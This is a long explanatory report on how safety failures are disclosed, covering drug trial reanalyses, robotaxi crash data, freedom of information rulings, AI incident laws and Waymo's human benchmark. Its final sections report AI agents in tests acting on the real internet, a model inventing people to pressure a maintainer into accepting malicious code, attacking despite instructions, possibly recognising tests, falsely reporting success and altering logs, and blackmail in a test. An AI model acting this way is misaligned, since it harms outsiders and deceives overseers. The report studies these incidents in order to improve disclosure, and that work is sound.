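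The argument continued after the release. Dobson, Whitley and colleagues (2015), in *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults*, analyzed individual patients' data from many of the same trials and found that 0.6% of the infected patients who took Tamiflu went into hospital, against 1.7% of those on placebo. A foundation that had received money from Roche paid for the analysis.

The two teams disagreed mainly because they counted different patients. Jefferson and colleagues included everyone who had entered the trials with flu-like symptoms, whether or not they turned out to have influenza. Dobson and colleagues focused on people with confirmed infections, in whom an influenza drug is more likely to work. The first approach reflects how doctors often prescribe, before they have a test result. It also avoids a possible bias. The trials confirmed some infections by looking for antibodies,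 and Jefferson and colleagues suspected that Tamiflu reduced patients' antibody response. If so, some infected patients on the drug would not have been counted, and the confirmed cases in the drug group would no longer have been comparable with those in the other group.

The European regulators who worried about open trial data had predicted this kind of conflict, in which rival analysts draw opposite conclusions from the same trials. But the conflict was more useful than having one analysis and no way to check it, as before. Other scientists could now see that the analysts disagreed because they had chosen different patients, and could decide which choice suited their own question. The dispute also does not seem to have caused the kind of health scare the regulators feared, although Tamiflu is a short treatment for a usually mild illness, and a dispute over a heart drug might have gone worse.

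### Reanalyzing Study 329

In the 1990s, Study 329 tested the antidepressant paroxetine on 275 adolescents with major depression. The drug's manufacturer, now called GSK, paid for the trial. Keller, Ryan and colleagues (2001) reported the results in *Efficacy of paroxetine in the treatment of adolescent major depression* and concluded that the drug was "generally well tolerated and effective".

*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reached the opposite conclusion from the same trial. GSK had published its full trial report after a lawsuit by New York's attorney general, and it later gave the researchers access to the patients' case records. Over eight weeks, scores on a standard depression scale fell by 10.7 points in patients on paroxetine and 9.1 points in those on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The original article had relied on favorable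 outcomes that the trial's protocol did not specify. The reanalysis also found more suicidal thoughts and behavior among the patients on paroxetine than the article had made apparent.

The European regulators had feared that outside academics would pick out favorable outcomes. Here it happened in a trial that the company had sponsored, while the data was closed. Outsiders with access to the protocol and the patients' records then corrected it.

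The reanalysis also had weaknesses. Deciding whether a doctor's note describes suicidal behavior takes judgement, and two of the researchers had been expert witnesses in lawsuits against drug companies. GSK gave the researchers access to the records, about 77,000 pages, only through a remote connection, and they ran out of time after checking about a third of the patients' files. They did publish their coding, so anyone who doubts their classification can examine it.

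In 2003, twelve years before the 2015 paper, Britain's drug regulator told doctors not to prescribe paroxetine to depressed patients under 18, after GSK submitted more of its trial data. For about two years before that, doctors who relied on the published article had a falsely reassuring account of this trial. They weren't careless, since the article stated its conclusion plainly and they had nothing to compare it with.

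### Cases in which secrecy may have helped

Most of these cases became well known because secrecy failed. If a company hid a misleading figure, spared the public a needless panic and was never found out, there would be no law firm's report or reanalysis. Known scandals therefore can't show how often withholding does harm. The BMJ study is stronger evidence on this point because Lurie and colleagues started from the FDA's files, not from known scandals. It shows that leaving out serious findings was common, but not how much harm this did.

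Individual cases can still disprove the general claim that withholding context protects a product from being misjudged. Tesla's robotaxis looked more blameworthy when their narratives were hidden.

Secrecy may have been useful in two ways after the Cruise crash. A contractor at the scene photographed blood and skin on the road, and Cruise told the contractor to hand in the phone instead of posting the pictures to the usual internal channel. The contractor believed this was to protect the injured woman's privacy. Withholding such pictures from the public as well probably spared her and her family some distress, and readers lost nothing, because Cruise could have described the dragging in a sentence.

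The other example directly involves misreading. If the fire department had waited until it knew about the Nissan, the false story might not have spread so quickly. But witnesses could still have posted pictures of a woman under a driverless car, and silence from officials might have made the rumors worse. At best the example supports a delay of a few hours while officials find out what happened, since Cruise had the exonerating video almost at once.

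The clearest successes for secrecy come from computer security. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that directs internet traffic. He told the companies that could repair it and kept the details from everyone else until those companies released their fixes together that July. Publishing sooner would have helped criminals redirect people to fake websites. Kaminsky withheld the details to prevent attacks, not because he feared people would misread them, and he always intended to publish them once users had had time to install the fixes.

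## How courts and agencies have answered the argument

US and British freedom of information laws let agencies withhold information to prevent attacks, as Kaminsky did. They give agencies much less room to withhold a true record because people might misunderstand it. Agencies have had more success with that reason when the law let them choose what to publish.

### US freedom of information law

Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Courts read the exemptions narrowly, and the agency has to justify using one, as a federal court explained in *Jigsaw Productions v. SEC* (2026). Since 2016, the agency has usually also had to show that it can foresee harm to an interest the exemption protects. For example, an agency that withholds a record to protect someone's privacy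 has to show a risk to privacy, and the risk that newspapers will misread the record doesn't count.

Confusion does matter under the exemption for internal deliberations. According to Department of Justice training slides, one purpose of the exemption is to "guard against public confusion" about rationales that an agency considered but did not adopt. Suppose an engineer at NHTSA writes a memo recommending a recall because of a steering fault, but the agency orders the recall because of a braking fault. Someone who read only the memo would misunderstand why the agency ordered the recall.

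This protection would not cover a crash count. It generally excludes factual material, as Mulvey, Aponte and Rossini explain in *Exemption 5*, a set of slides for people who handle FOIA requests. NHTSA might therefore withhold the engineer's recommendation but would have to release the number of crashes it was based on. The exemption also guards against confusion about why the government acted, not about how dangerous a car is.

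Tire makers tried a broader version of the argument in the 2000s. After fatal rollovers involving Ford Explorers with Firestone tires, Congress passed a law in 2000 that required manufacturers to send NHTSA early information about defects, injuries and deaths. The Rubber Manufacturers Association fought to keep this data from the public, arguing in part that it would cause unwarranted concern and lawsuits, according to Automotive Fleet's *Appeals Court Rules Government Can't Withhold Car Accident Data from Public* (2008). The association lost, but the court was deciding whether the 2000 law itself required secrecy, so it did not have to decide whether the public's concern would be unwarranted.

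### The Washington Post's case against NHTSA

The Washington Post sued NHTSA for details that the agency had redacted from its records of driver-assistance crashes, and Tesla joined the case to oppose their release. *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries 'Competitive Harm' Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure* (Hurd, 2025) quotes a motion in which Tesla argued that competitors might "draw speculative conclusions" about a version of its technology. Tesla said these conclusions could be flawed, because the reports might reflect only preliminary investigations, and that competitors could use the conclusions to promote their own cars. Tesla therefore argued that misreading could lead to a specific harm, which was business lost to a rival.

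The court ruled on March 25, 2026. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) summarizes the decision, which gave neither side everything it wanted.

| Information in the crash records | Result |
|---|---|
| Tesla's hardware and software versions | NHTSA may withhold it |
| Tesla's crash narratives | NHTSA may withhold them |
| Redacted information from other manufacturers | NHTSA had not justified withholding it |
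| Whether Tesla's system was operating in the conditions it was designed for | NHTSA had not shown that release would cause harm; still in dispute |
| Exact crash locations | Undecided until the court knows more about the risk to privacy |

A court allowed NHTSA to withhold the versions and narratives because disclosing them would cause competitive harm, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). The court asked whether Tesla normally kept the information private and whether releasing it would damage Tesla's business. Tesla's evidence filled gaps in NHTSA's case, while the other manufacturers' requests for confidentiality were not enough by themselves. The Post pointed out that Tesla drivers can see their own car's data on a phone or touchscreen. The court replied that the combined data Tesla gave the government was still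 confidential.

None of these tests depends on whether readers would understand the narratives. Readers can still count Tesla's driver-assistance crashes, but the court has allowed NHTSA to withhold the accounts of how they happened. Tesla later released narratives only for its robotaxis, so readers still lacked much of the context for the count its executives had complained about.

### The British answer

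The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces Britain's freedom of information law, has addressed the argument more directly. According to its guidance, *Finding and preparing the information*, a public authority cannot refuse a request simply because it knows the information is out of date, incomplete or inaccurate. The authority should normally explain what is wrong with the information or add context. Altering the record to avoid disclosure is a crime.

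The ICO will normally reject the argument that an authority should withhold information because it is inaccurate, but it accepts that there may be "strong and persuasive arguments" for doing so in a few cases if the authority ties them to a specific exemption. For example, suppose a hospital has miscalculated the death rate for a treatment and a journalist requests the figure. The hospital should normally release it with a correction. If it had good evidence that patients would abandon the treatment despite the correction and some would die, it could try to rely on the exemption for health and safety.

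Many of the British exemptions also require the authority to weigh the public interest in disclosure against the public interest in secrecy. In *The public interest test* (2016), the ICO advised that arguments about misunderstanding "usually carry little weight". Local Government Lawyer reported that the ICO later revised this guidance to clarify what authorities should do when information is misleading or people could misunderstand it.

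Under the British approach, an official who predicts a misreading must also explain why a few sentences of context would not prevent the harm, which is the fifth step of the misinterpretation argument.

### NASA's survey of pilots

NASA spent $11.3 million on an aviation safety survey that questioned about 24,000 airline pilots and 5,000 other pilots between 2001 and 2004, according to AIN's *NASA Set To Release Pilot Safety Survey* (2007). SpaceNews reported that pilots described more bird strikes, near collisions and runway incidents than other government monitoring systems had recorded. The Associated Press asked for the results, and NASA refused after 14 months.

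Thomas Luedtke, a senior NASA official, wrote that releasing the survey data could affect "the public confidence in, and the commercial welfare of," airlines and other aviation companies. This is a weaker reason than the misinterpretation argument, because he did not claim that passengers would misunderstand the survey. CBS News quoted him acknowledging that the results gave a "comprehensive picture" of parts of the industry. If so, passengers who lost confidence after reading them might have been better informed.

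NASA then said that its main reason had been pilots' privacy. The data no longer named pilots or airlines, but an official told The Christian Science Monitor (*Pilot survey on safety*) that a remark might still identify someone and that releasing the data would make future surveys harder. The concern is serious because pilots who admit mistakes need to trust the promise of anonymity, but NASA could have removed the identifying remarks and published the totals.

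Congress and safety experts criticized the refusal, and NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, reversed it. The responses NASA released at the end of 2007 helped readers very little. They were raw and heavily redacted, and NASA did not intend to analyze them, according to AIN's *NASA Releases Pilot Survey Results* (2008). The Los Angeles Times' *NASA releases partial results of pilot survey* quoted one pilot who had written that "pilots asleep on flight deck is a problem". Readers could not tell from this remark how often it happened.

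NASA had warned that nobody had properly vetted the survey's methods, and a later review reported that the survey was flawed, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Pilot Survey Was Flawed, Says Report*. The agency therefore had a real concern about accuracy, but it could have published the results and described their weaknesses. Because it first cited the airlines' commercial welfare, that concern looked like an excuse. Griffin told Congress that NASA had been wrong to close the project without fully analyzing the data and publishing a final report.

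### Bird strikes

In March 2009, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made almost all of the argument that publishing safety data misleads the public. Two months earlier, geese had knocked out both engines of a US Airways jet, which ditched in the Hudson River. After the accident, the Associated Press asked for the FAA's database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. The agency had always withheld the names of the airports and airlines involved.

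The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2009) proposed to protect the agency's database of wildlife strikes from disclosure. Airports differed in how thoroughly they reported strikes, in their surroundings and in how much wildlife lived nearby. The FAA therefore argued that releasing the data without proper analysis would "produce an inaccurate perception" of individual airports and airlines. It also feared that, because reporting was voluntary, airports that looked bad would stop reporting, leaving it with less information about the hazard.

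The FAA was right that uneven reporting distorts comparisons between airports, as it does between carmakers. But its public reports combined data from all the airports, so a passenger or local official who wanted to know about one airport had no better source than the withheld data.

Public comments opposed secrecy five to one. One engineer compared the plan to hiding which roads are dangerous in winter to protect the businesses along them, according to AviationPros' *FAA Makes Public its Airplane-bird Strike Data* (2009). The transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, overruled the FAA, which put the database online that April. The agency's notice, *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program; National Wildlife Aircraft Hazard Database* (2009), reported 47 comments but did not answer the agency's earlier argument, so LaHood's decision shows that the argument was unpopular without showing that it was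 wrong.

Later reporting is a better test, and it did not collapse as feared. The FAA recorded 7,666 strikes in 2007, then a record, and more than 17,000 in 2019. Some airports may still have become more reluctant to report, since more flights, more birds and the fame of the Hudson landing could all have raised the total.

Several commenters suggested addressing uneven reporting by making it compulsory rather than by keeping the data secret. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had recommended compulsory reporting in 1999, but the FAA had refused. The FAA conceded that its database held only about a fifth of all strikes. Secrecy would have hidden this gap from the public, and the FAA's own analysts would still have lacked the missing reports.

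### The consumer complaint database

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) first rejected the misinterpretation argument and then adopted it. The bureau publishes complaints about banks, lenders and other financial companies. Like spontaneous reports about medicines, these complaints are unverified and come only from people who think something went wrong.

In 2018 the CFPB asked whether it should keep publishing consumer complaints, and it received nearly 26,000 comments. The following year it decided to continue publishing everything, including customers' own accounts. In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to Enhance Consumer Complaint Database*, the bureau promised more prominent warnings that the complaints were not a statistical sample. It also said it would keep exploring ways to add companies' size and market share, which would have given readers a denominator for the complaint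 counts.

Some consumer advocates distrusted the new warnings, which told readers to regard unproven allegations "as opinion, not fact". Ed Mierzwinski of the U.S. Public Interest Research Group thought the bureau was trying to imply that people should not trust the complaints (the Los Angeles Times' *Trump's consumer agency says you shouldn't trust its own complaint database* (2019)). Context like this can also mislead people if it persuades them to dismiss a real pattern of bad treatment.

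On August 14, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reversed its decision and stopped publishing the customers' accounts and the charts based on complaint data. It argued that the accounts were one-sided, confused consumers and "needlessly" harmed companies' reputations. It added that people should be able to rely on the bureau for authoritative information. This is its best point, since readers may give an allegation more weight when they find it on a government website, even with a warning beside it.

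But the complaints had been just as one-sided in 2019. The CFPB wrote that "many years of experience" had shown that publication was confusing and of little use, but it gave no figures or examples. It also did not explain why adding market share and company size would not have helped.

Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Ends Publication of Consumer Complaint Narratives and Data Visualizations* (2026) sets out the industry's more specific objections, that some politicians and consumer groups treated complaints as if the bureau had checked them and that some customers complained about the wrong company. A company wrongly named in a complaint has suffered a real injustice, and a general warning does little for it. A correction or a published reply would do more, and in 2019 the bureau planned to explore giving companies more room to reply.

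The law requires the CFPB to maintain the complaint database, so the bureau removed only consumers' written accounts and the charts. A reader who finds 500 complaints against a bank can no longer read in the database what the new ones are about, which makes the number harder to interpret. The bureau moved the older accounts to another part of its website and said it would release certain data in response to FOIA requests.

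Publishing the accounts was optional, so the CFPB needed no exemption to stop. It did not have to convince a judge that confusion was likely or that added context would not prevent it.

### True statements that mislead

Companies can make a constitutional version of the argument when the government requires them to disclose the information themselves. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, but since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court has allowed the government to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement serves a legitimate purpose and is not unduly burdensome. Lower courts have recognized that a literally true statement can fail this test because it is misleading.

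In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), a federal appeals court refused to block a rule in Berkeley, California, that made shops tell customers that carrying a switched-on phone in a pocket or bra might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allowed. The phone industry objected that the notice made this sound dangerous, although the guidelines include a wide margin of safety. Two of the three judges found the notice true and not misleading. The third thought ordinary readers would conclude that carrying a phone in a pocket was unsafe.

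In 2020 a lower court struck down the notice, ruling that it conflicted with federal regulation. The Federal Communications Commission had told the court that the notice would give people a false idea of the risk. That objection, which had earlier failed as a free speech argument, helped to defeat the notice.

In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the same appeals court blocked a cancer warning that California required on products containing the weedkiller glyphosate. California required the warning because an international research agency had classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, but the US Environmental Protection Agency and several other regulators disagreed. Glyphosate was indeed on California's list of chemicals "known to the state" to cause cancer, but a shopper would probably have taken those words to mean that scientists had settled the question.

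California then proposed a longer warning that described the disagreement. Two of the three judges rejected that too, because its overall message was still that glyphosate was dangerous. This decision is the most difficult one for advocates of disclosure with context, because the warning they rejected had included context.

The ruling's reach is limited, though. The judges objected to a disputed scientific conclusion, whereas a company's crash count and miles driven are facts it can check. California also wanted sellers to deliver the warning to their own customers, but NHTSA publishes its crash tables in its own name. The government is free to publish an opinion that it cannot force a company to print.

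### Incident reports under AI laws

AI laws mostly require incident reports to go to officials instead of the public. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The legislature said it exempted them because they might contain information that could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. It did not cite the risk that people would misread them.

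SB 53 also distinguishes between tests and ordinary use. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can count as a critical safety incident, but not if it does so in a test designed to provoke that behavior. An elicited failure like Claude Opus 4's blackmail would therefore not become an official incident just because a developer's test produced it.

From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that combines the incidents and removes the developers' names. If it lists six incidents, readers won't know whether six developers had one each or one developer had all six, or how much people used the models. Removing the names prevents fair comparisons between developers as well as unfair ones.

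Developers must publish their safety policies and a report on each new frontier model. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must say what kind of information they removed and why. Readers at least learn that something is missing, unlike the customers in the earlier examples, whose developers stayed silent.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office will publish annual reports. As in California, the government learns about individual incidents first and decides how to describe them to the public.

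Allmendinger and colleagues point out that in the European Union, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to the authorities that supervise products on the market, but not to the public. The EU's AI Act requires officials to protect confidential information they receive. Its stated grounds include trade secrets, the effectiveness of inspections, and public and national security, but again not the risk that the public will misunderstand the information.

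A US court has also considered records about the government's own AI. The publisher Tax Analysts asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for the "data cards" on its AI models, and the IRS tried to withhold much of the information under the exemption for law enforcement techniques. In October 2026 the court ruled partly for each side, according to the Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview*.

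Investors get some information that other people do not. US-listed companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, including risks from AI. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings companies made before and after them. Earlier filings had mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

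## What disclosure with context looks like

Laws on AI incidents mostly specify who receives a report and how soon, and less often what information a reader needs to understand it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, is a good model for providing that information. The institute had discovered that AI agents in one of its security tests had acted against real people and organizations on the open internet. The report gives the number of failures and the number of test runs, the settings, what the institute did not yet know and the changes it was making.

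A complete record of failures has eight parts, each of which prevents a particular mistake.

| Part | Mistake it prevents | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | Taking the most heavily used product for the most dangerous | Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, 271.3 million miles through June 2026 |
| Comparator | Judging a product against perfection | Waymo shows a human crash rate beside its own |
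| Severity | Counting a scrape like a broken leg | Waymo reports serious injuries separately from all injuries |
| Cause or fault | Blaming the product for someone else's error | Tesla's robotaxi narratives show which vehicle struck the other |
| Conditions | Applying a test result to ordinary use | UK AISI disclosed that it had turned off safeguards that customers' versions have |
| Uncertainty | Mistaking luck for a real difference | Gray Swan gives intervals for its cheating rates |
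| What was not tested | Taking silence for safety | Waymo explains that its comparison leaves out freeways |
| What was fixed | Treating a repaired fault as current, or a current one as repaired | UK AISI listed its new controls on internet access |

The easiest thing for a company to leave out of a disclosure is what it did not test, because readers rarely notice the gap. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which turned out to contain a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

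The figure of 481 million shows how extensively Anthropic searched, but four in 481 million is not a failure rate. The wider search deliberately included many records unrelated to security tests, and its first stage flagged only 9.2 million for closer review. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of runs in which a model could have reached the internet.

When a company reports that it has fixed a safety problem, it should give the date of the fix and a new measurement. It should also keep the old figure in the record, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the product improved or the company just replaced an embarrassing number.

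### Drug facts boxes

Some of the best evidence that ordinary readers can use this kind of context comes from medicine. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin developed the drug facts box, a one-page table showing what happens to people who take a drug and to people who don't. In 2009, they and Gilbert Welch published two randomized trials in which American adults read real drug advertisements with either the usual fine print or a facts box in its place.

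| What readers knew or chose | Fine print | Facts box |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that one heartburn drug worked much better than the other | 8% | 70% |
| Would choose the better heartburn drug | 31% | 68% |
| Could state how much a statin reduced risk | 9% | 72% |

The heartburn trial had 231 participants, and the trial with the statin, a drug that helps prevent heart disease, had 219. Among people who read the fine print, 65% overestimated the statin's benefit by a factor of ten or more because they were missing context.

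The boxes contained figures that the fine print lacked, so the trials don't show how much the table itself helped. *Risk communication in tables versus text*, a 2020 trial, found the same weakness in most earlier studies and gave 2,305 British adults identical facts in either a table or text. Comprehension was 0.39 standard deviations higher with the table, which would put the average table reader ahead of about 65% of text readers. After six weeks the advantage had shrunk to 0.12. The format did not change which treatment people chose or how much they trusted the information.

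Whether the numbers or the layout produced the effect matters little for the misinterpretation argument, since a regulator can require both. But the evidence is more limited than the 2009 figures suggest. According to *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People’s Comprehension*, a guideline on health information could include only two small trials of fact boxes. Both were favorable, but the guideline made no clear recommendation.

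Another trial concerned the mistake of assuming that a drug caused any symptom that followed it. Standard leaflets list side effects without showing how often the same symptoms occur in people who don't take the drug. *Alternative package leaflets improve people’s understanding of drug side effects*, a randomized survey from 2018, found that readers understood side effects better with an alternative leaflet, such as a drug facts box. The researchers found no earlier work on whether people understood the causal claims in leaflets.

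A facts box can also make a disappointing product look worse. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a review that Woloshin co-wrote, reproduces the box for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. The box shows that the two main trials, taken together, found no meaningful difference from placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning. It also gives figures for brain swelling and bleeding beside that result.

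All of these boxes rely on controlled trials for a comparison group, so nobody can make a proper facts box from spontaneous reports alone. Judging by the HPV vaccine experiment, a table may also do little to counter a vivid story.

### Who should write it, and when

When the FDA refuses a drug, it writes a complete response letter for the company and later publishes a redacted copy. The European Medicines Agency writes its assessment report for publication. When it refuses a drug or a company withdraws an application, the agency usually publishes a report on that outcome or a set of questions and answers for the public.

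Craven (2026), in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*, reports that Gabriela Lenarczyk and colleagues compared the two systems and called the American letters "raw and granular but redacted" and the European reports "more narrative and synthesized". A newcomer can follow the European report more easily but depends on the agency's choice of what to include. The American letter gives the reviewers' own words, except where the FDA has blacked them out.

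Lenarczyk and colleagues propose that the FDA keep publishing the letters and add the context they lack. It would set a deadline for publishing each letter and keep a log of updates. Where redactions made a letter unreadable, it would add a short, neutral summary of why it had not approved the drug. A company that wanted a redaction would have to identify the page and line and explain why the passage was a trade secret or confidential commercial information, and the FDA would decide. Lenarczyk told Craven that deadlines and summaries were mainly a matter of workflow and resources. Redacting old letters would take more work, so the FDA could start with a pilot covering the most important applications.

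This is a sensible division of labor. The company knows its own secrets but has a stake in how the refusal looks, and companies left to describe their own refusals have disclosed little. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* found that applicants had made public only 5.4% of the FDA's reasons for refusing even to accept their applications for review. The FDA has a stake too, because it would be summarizing its own decision and could play down a disagreement among its reviewers. Readers can check for this only if they also have the letter.

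Disclosure involves a trade-off between speed and accuracy, and a dated first account followed by dated corrections is usually better than one late report. The UK institute discovered its incident on July 28, 2026, and published an account on August 4, stating that it could not yet tell how far the agents had understood that they were acting in the real world. It published its analysis of the causes on October 23. If it had waited for that analysis, other testers using similar settings would have gone nearly three months without a warning.

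### Waymo's human benchmark

Waymo publishes a fuller comparison with human drivers than any other self-driving company has made, and it chose the benchmark itself.

Waymo counts the crashes it must report to NHTSA in which someone was hurt or an airbag inflated, whoever was at fault. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was in a legal parking space, because police records omit such vehicles too. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and miles driven in the same cities, excluding freeways. Waymo then raises the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

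Finally, Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for where its cars drive. Suppose people have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and drive the same number of miles in each. The city average is four. If a robotaxi company does 80% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2, or 5.2. A company with a rate of 4.5 would look worse than human drivers if compared with the city average, but better if compared with the adjusted benchmark.

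| Crashes per million miles, through June 2026 | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row is based on few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark predicts, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. An exact 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%, even if the benchmark is exactly right.

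Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta. It had none in 8.6 million miles, but the human benchmark predicts only about 1.9 over that distance, so a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have none about 15% of the time. In an earlier blog update, Waymo gave a more informative figure than the percentage, the expected number of serious crashes in Atlanta, which was then about 1.2 over 5.4 million miles.

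Without Waymo's 32% correction for underreporting, the human injury rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo concedes that a national figure may not fit its cities, because underreporting varies from place to place, and that a confidence interval for the correction is hard to calculate.

The city figures are even more sensitive. Waymo's injury rate is 90% below the human benchmark in San Francisco and 71% below it in Phoenix, even though its own rate is slightly higher in San Francisco (0.67 against 0.56). The difference comes from the benchmarks, which are 6.71 for San Francisco and 1.95 for Phoenix. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted different crashes over an earlier period and found the opposite order, with Waymo 35% below human drivers in San Francisco and 76% below them in Phoenix, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds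 lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Both sets of figures could be right, but a company free to choose between them could publish the city ranking it preferred.

These choices affect how large Waymo's advantage is much more than whether it has one. The human injury benchmark would have to be 5.6 times too high for the difference to disappear, and no single adjustment described here is close to that large.

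Waymo says it follows a published checklist of good practice for such studies, which is becoming an international standard. This would limit a company's freedom to pick a flattering method. But a researcher named Scanlon is lead author on both the checklist and the benchmarks, so the checklist is not a fully independent check. It would be better for a regulator or standards body to choose the comparator before seeing the results.

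Outsiders can already check part of Waymo's work. Waymo lists the federal report numbers behind each of its results, so they can read the reports and redo the count. They still have to rely on Waymo for the mileage, and they would need to know where its cars drove, as well as how far, to redo the adjustment for location.

### The July 2026 test incident

In the UK institute's test, agents had to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The institute ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions outside the simulation. In the most serious, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm.

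A reporter could have written truthfully about one incident, ten runs or 19 actions. The overall failure rate was 8%, but none of the models failed at that rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's own model failed in nine of 43 runs, and readers can calculate the other models' share from the institute's figures.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorized actions | Share |
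|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The usual confidence intervals would be too narrow because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts for other agents working on the same task, and later agents found and used them. A single bad run may therefore have led to others.

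The institute disclosed conditions that made the failures more likely. It had deliberately allowed internet access, developers' safeguards were off, and nobody had told the agents to stay off outside systems. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not finish the task within the rules. The institute added that the mistake did not fully explain the behavior, since agents also broke the rules in runs with correct instructions, and this kept the disclosure from sounding like an excuse.

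Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as part of the exercise. If it had good reason to think so, the failure would be less worrying. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation for the institute by replaying the attack in a simulation. They gave the model up to 16 extra pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider or that the internet was real. The model kept attacking in every replay they observed, although it often said, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays (12%, with an exact interval of about 3% to 31%).

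Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 similar scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. The researchers designed these scenarios to provoke this failure, so the 60% does not contradict the 21% from the original test, and neither figure measures how often the failure happens in ordinary use.

The low rates for newer models also need a caveat, because those models more often recognized that their behavior was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had become safer or had spotted the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about this. Both published their analyses, so customers at least know that the improvement is in dispute.

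Järviniemi and colleagues also disclosed two details that researchers often leave out. They excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from the replays because it so often treated its surroundings as simulated. They also labeled the quoted excerpts of the models' reasoning as "cherry-picked for clarity" from a small random set, so readers know not to treat them as typical.

### One bare result, rewritten

Suppose a developer's system card contains the sentence "The model failed in 4% of runs." A reader can't tell what the model did, how many runs there were or whether 4% is unusual. The invented entry below includes that information.

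> Testers set the model office tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. It falsely reported success in 20 of 500 runs (4%; 95% interval 2.5% to 6.1% for repeats of the same tasks). The developer's previous model did so in 45 of 500 (9%). In 17 of the 20 cases, a user could have found the problem by opening the file. In the other three, the model had also altered a log. The likely cause is training that rewarded finished tasks. Testers had turned off one safeguard that customers have. An AI grader identified the failures and may have missed some. The developer did not test tasks longer than an hour and does not know how often customers set impossible tasks. After the developer changed the training in September, the model falsely reported success in 6 of 500 runs on new tasks (1.2%). Approved researchers can read all 1,500 transcripts.

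The entry takes less than a minute to read, but most people will see only a fragment of it, so the opening sentences matter most. A journalist who needs one line can write that the model falsely reported success in 4% of runs "on tasks designed to be impossible", which includes the main condition with the number.

The entry gives no rate for ordinary use, because the developer doesn't know how often customers set impossible tasks. A developer that measured this could also publish an estimate for ordinary use.

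The interval also has a limit that the phrase "repeats of the same tasks" doesn't make explicit. As with Gray Swan's averages, all the failures could have come from a single task. Researchers who can read the transcripts would notice this at once.

### How context can mislead

A developer can make the same 4% look good or bad by choosing what to compare it with. It looks like progress next to the previous model's 9%, but if a rival's model scored 1% on the same tasks, it looks like a reason to buy that model instead. Both comparisons would be true, but this kind of selection would be easier to spot if every report used the same comparisons.

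The placement of a finding can also mislead readers. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that safety had worsened in several respects. For example, tests by the UK institute showed that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research tasks. Simula, a Norwegian research organization, objected in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had put such findings "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". It found a similar pattern in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

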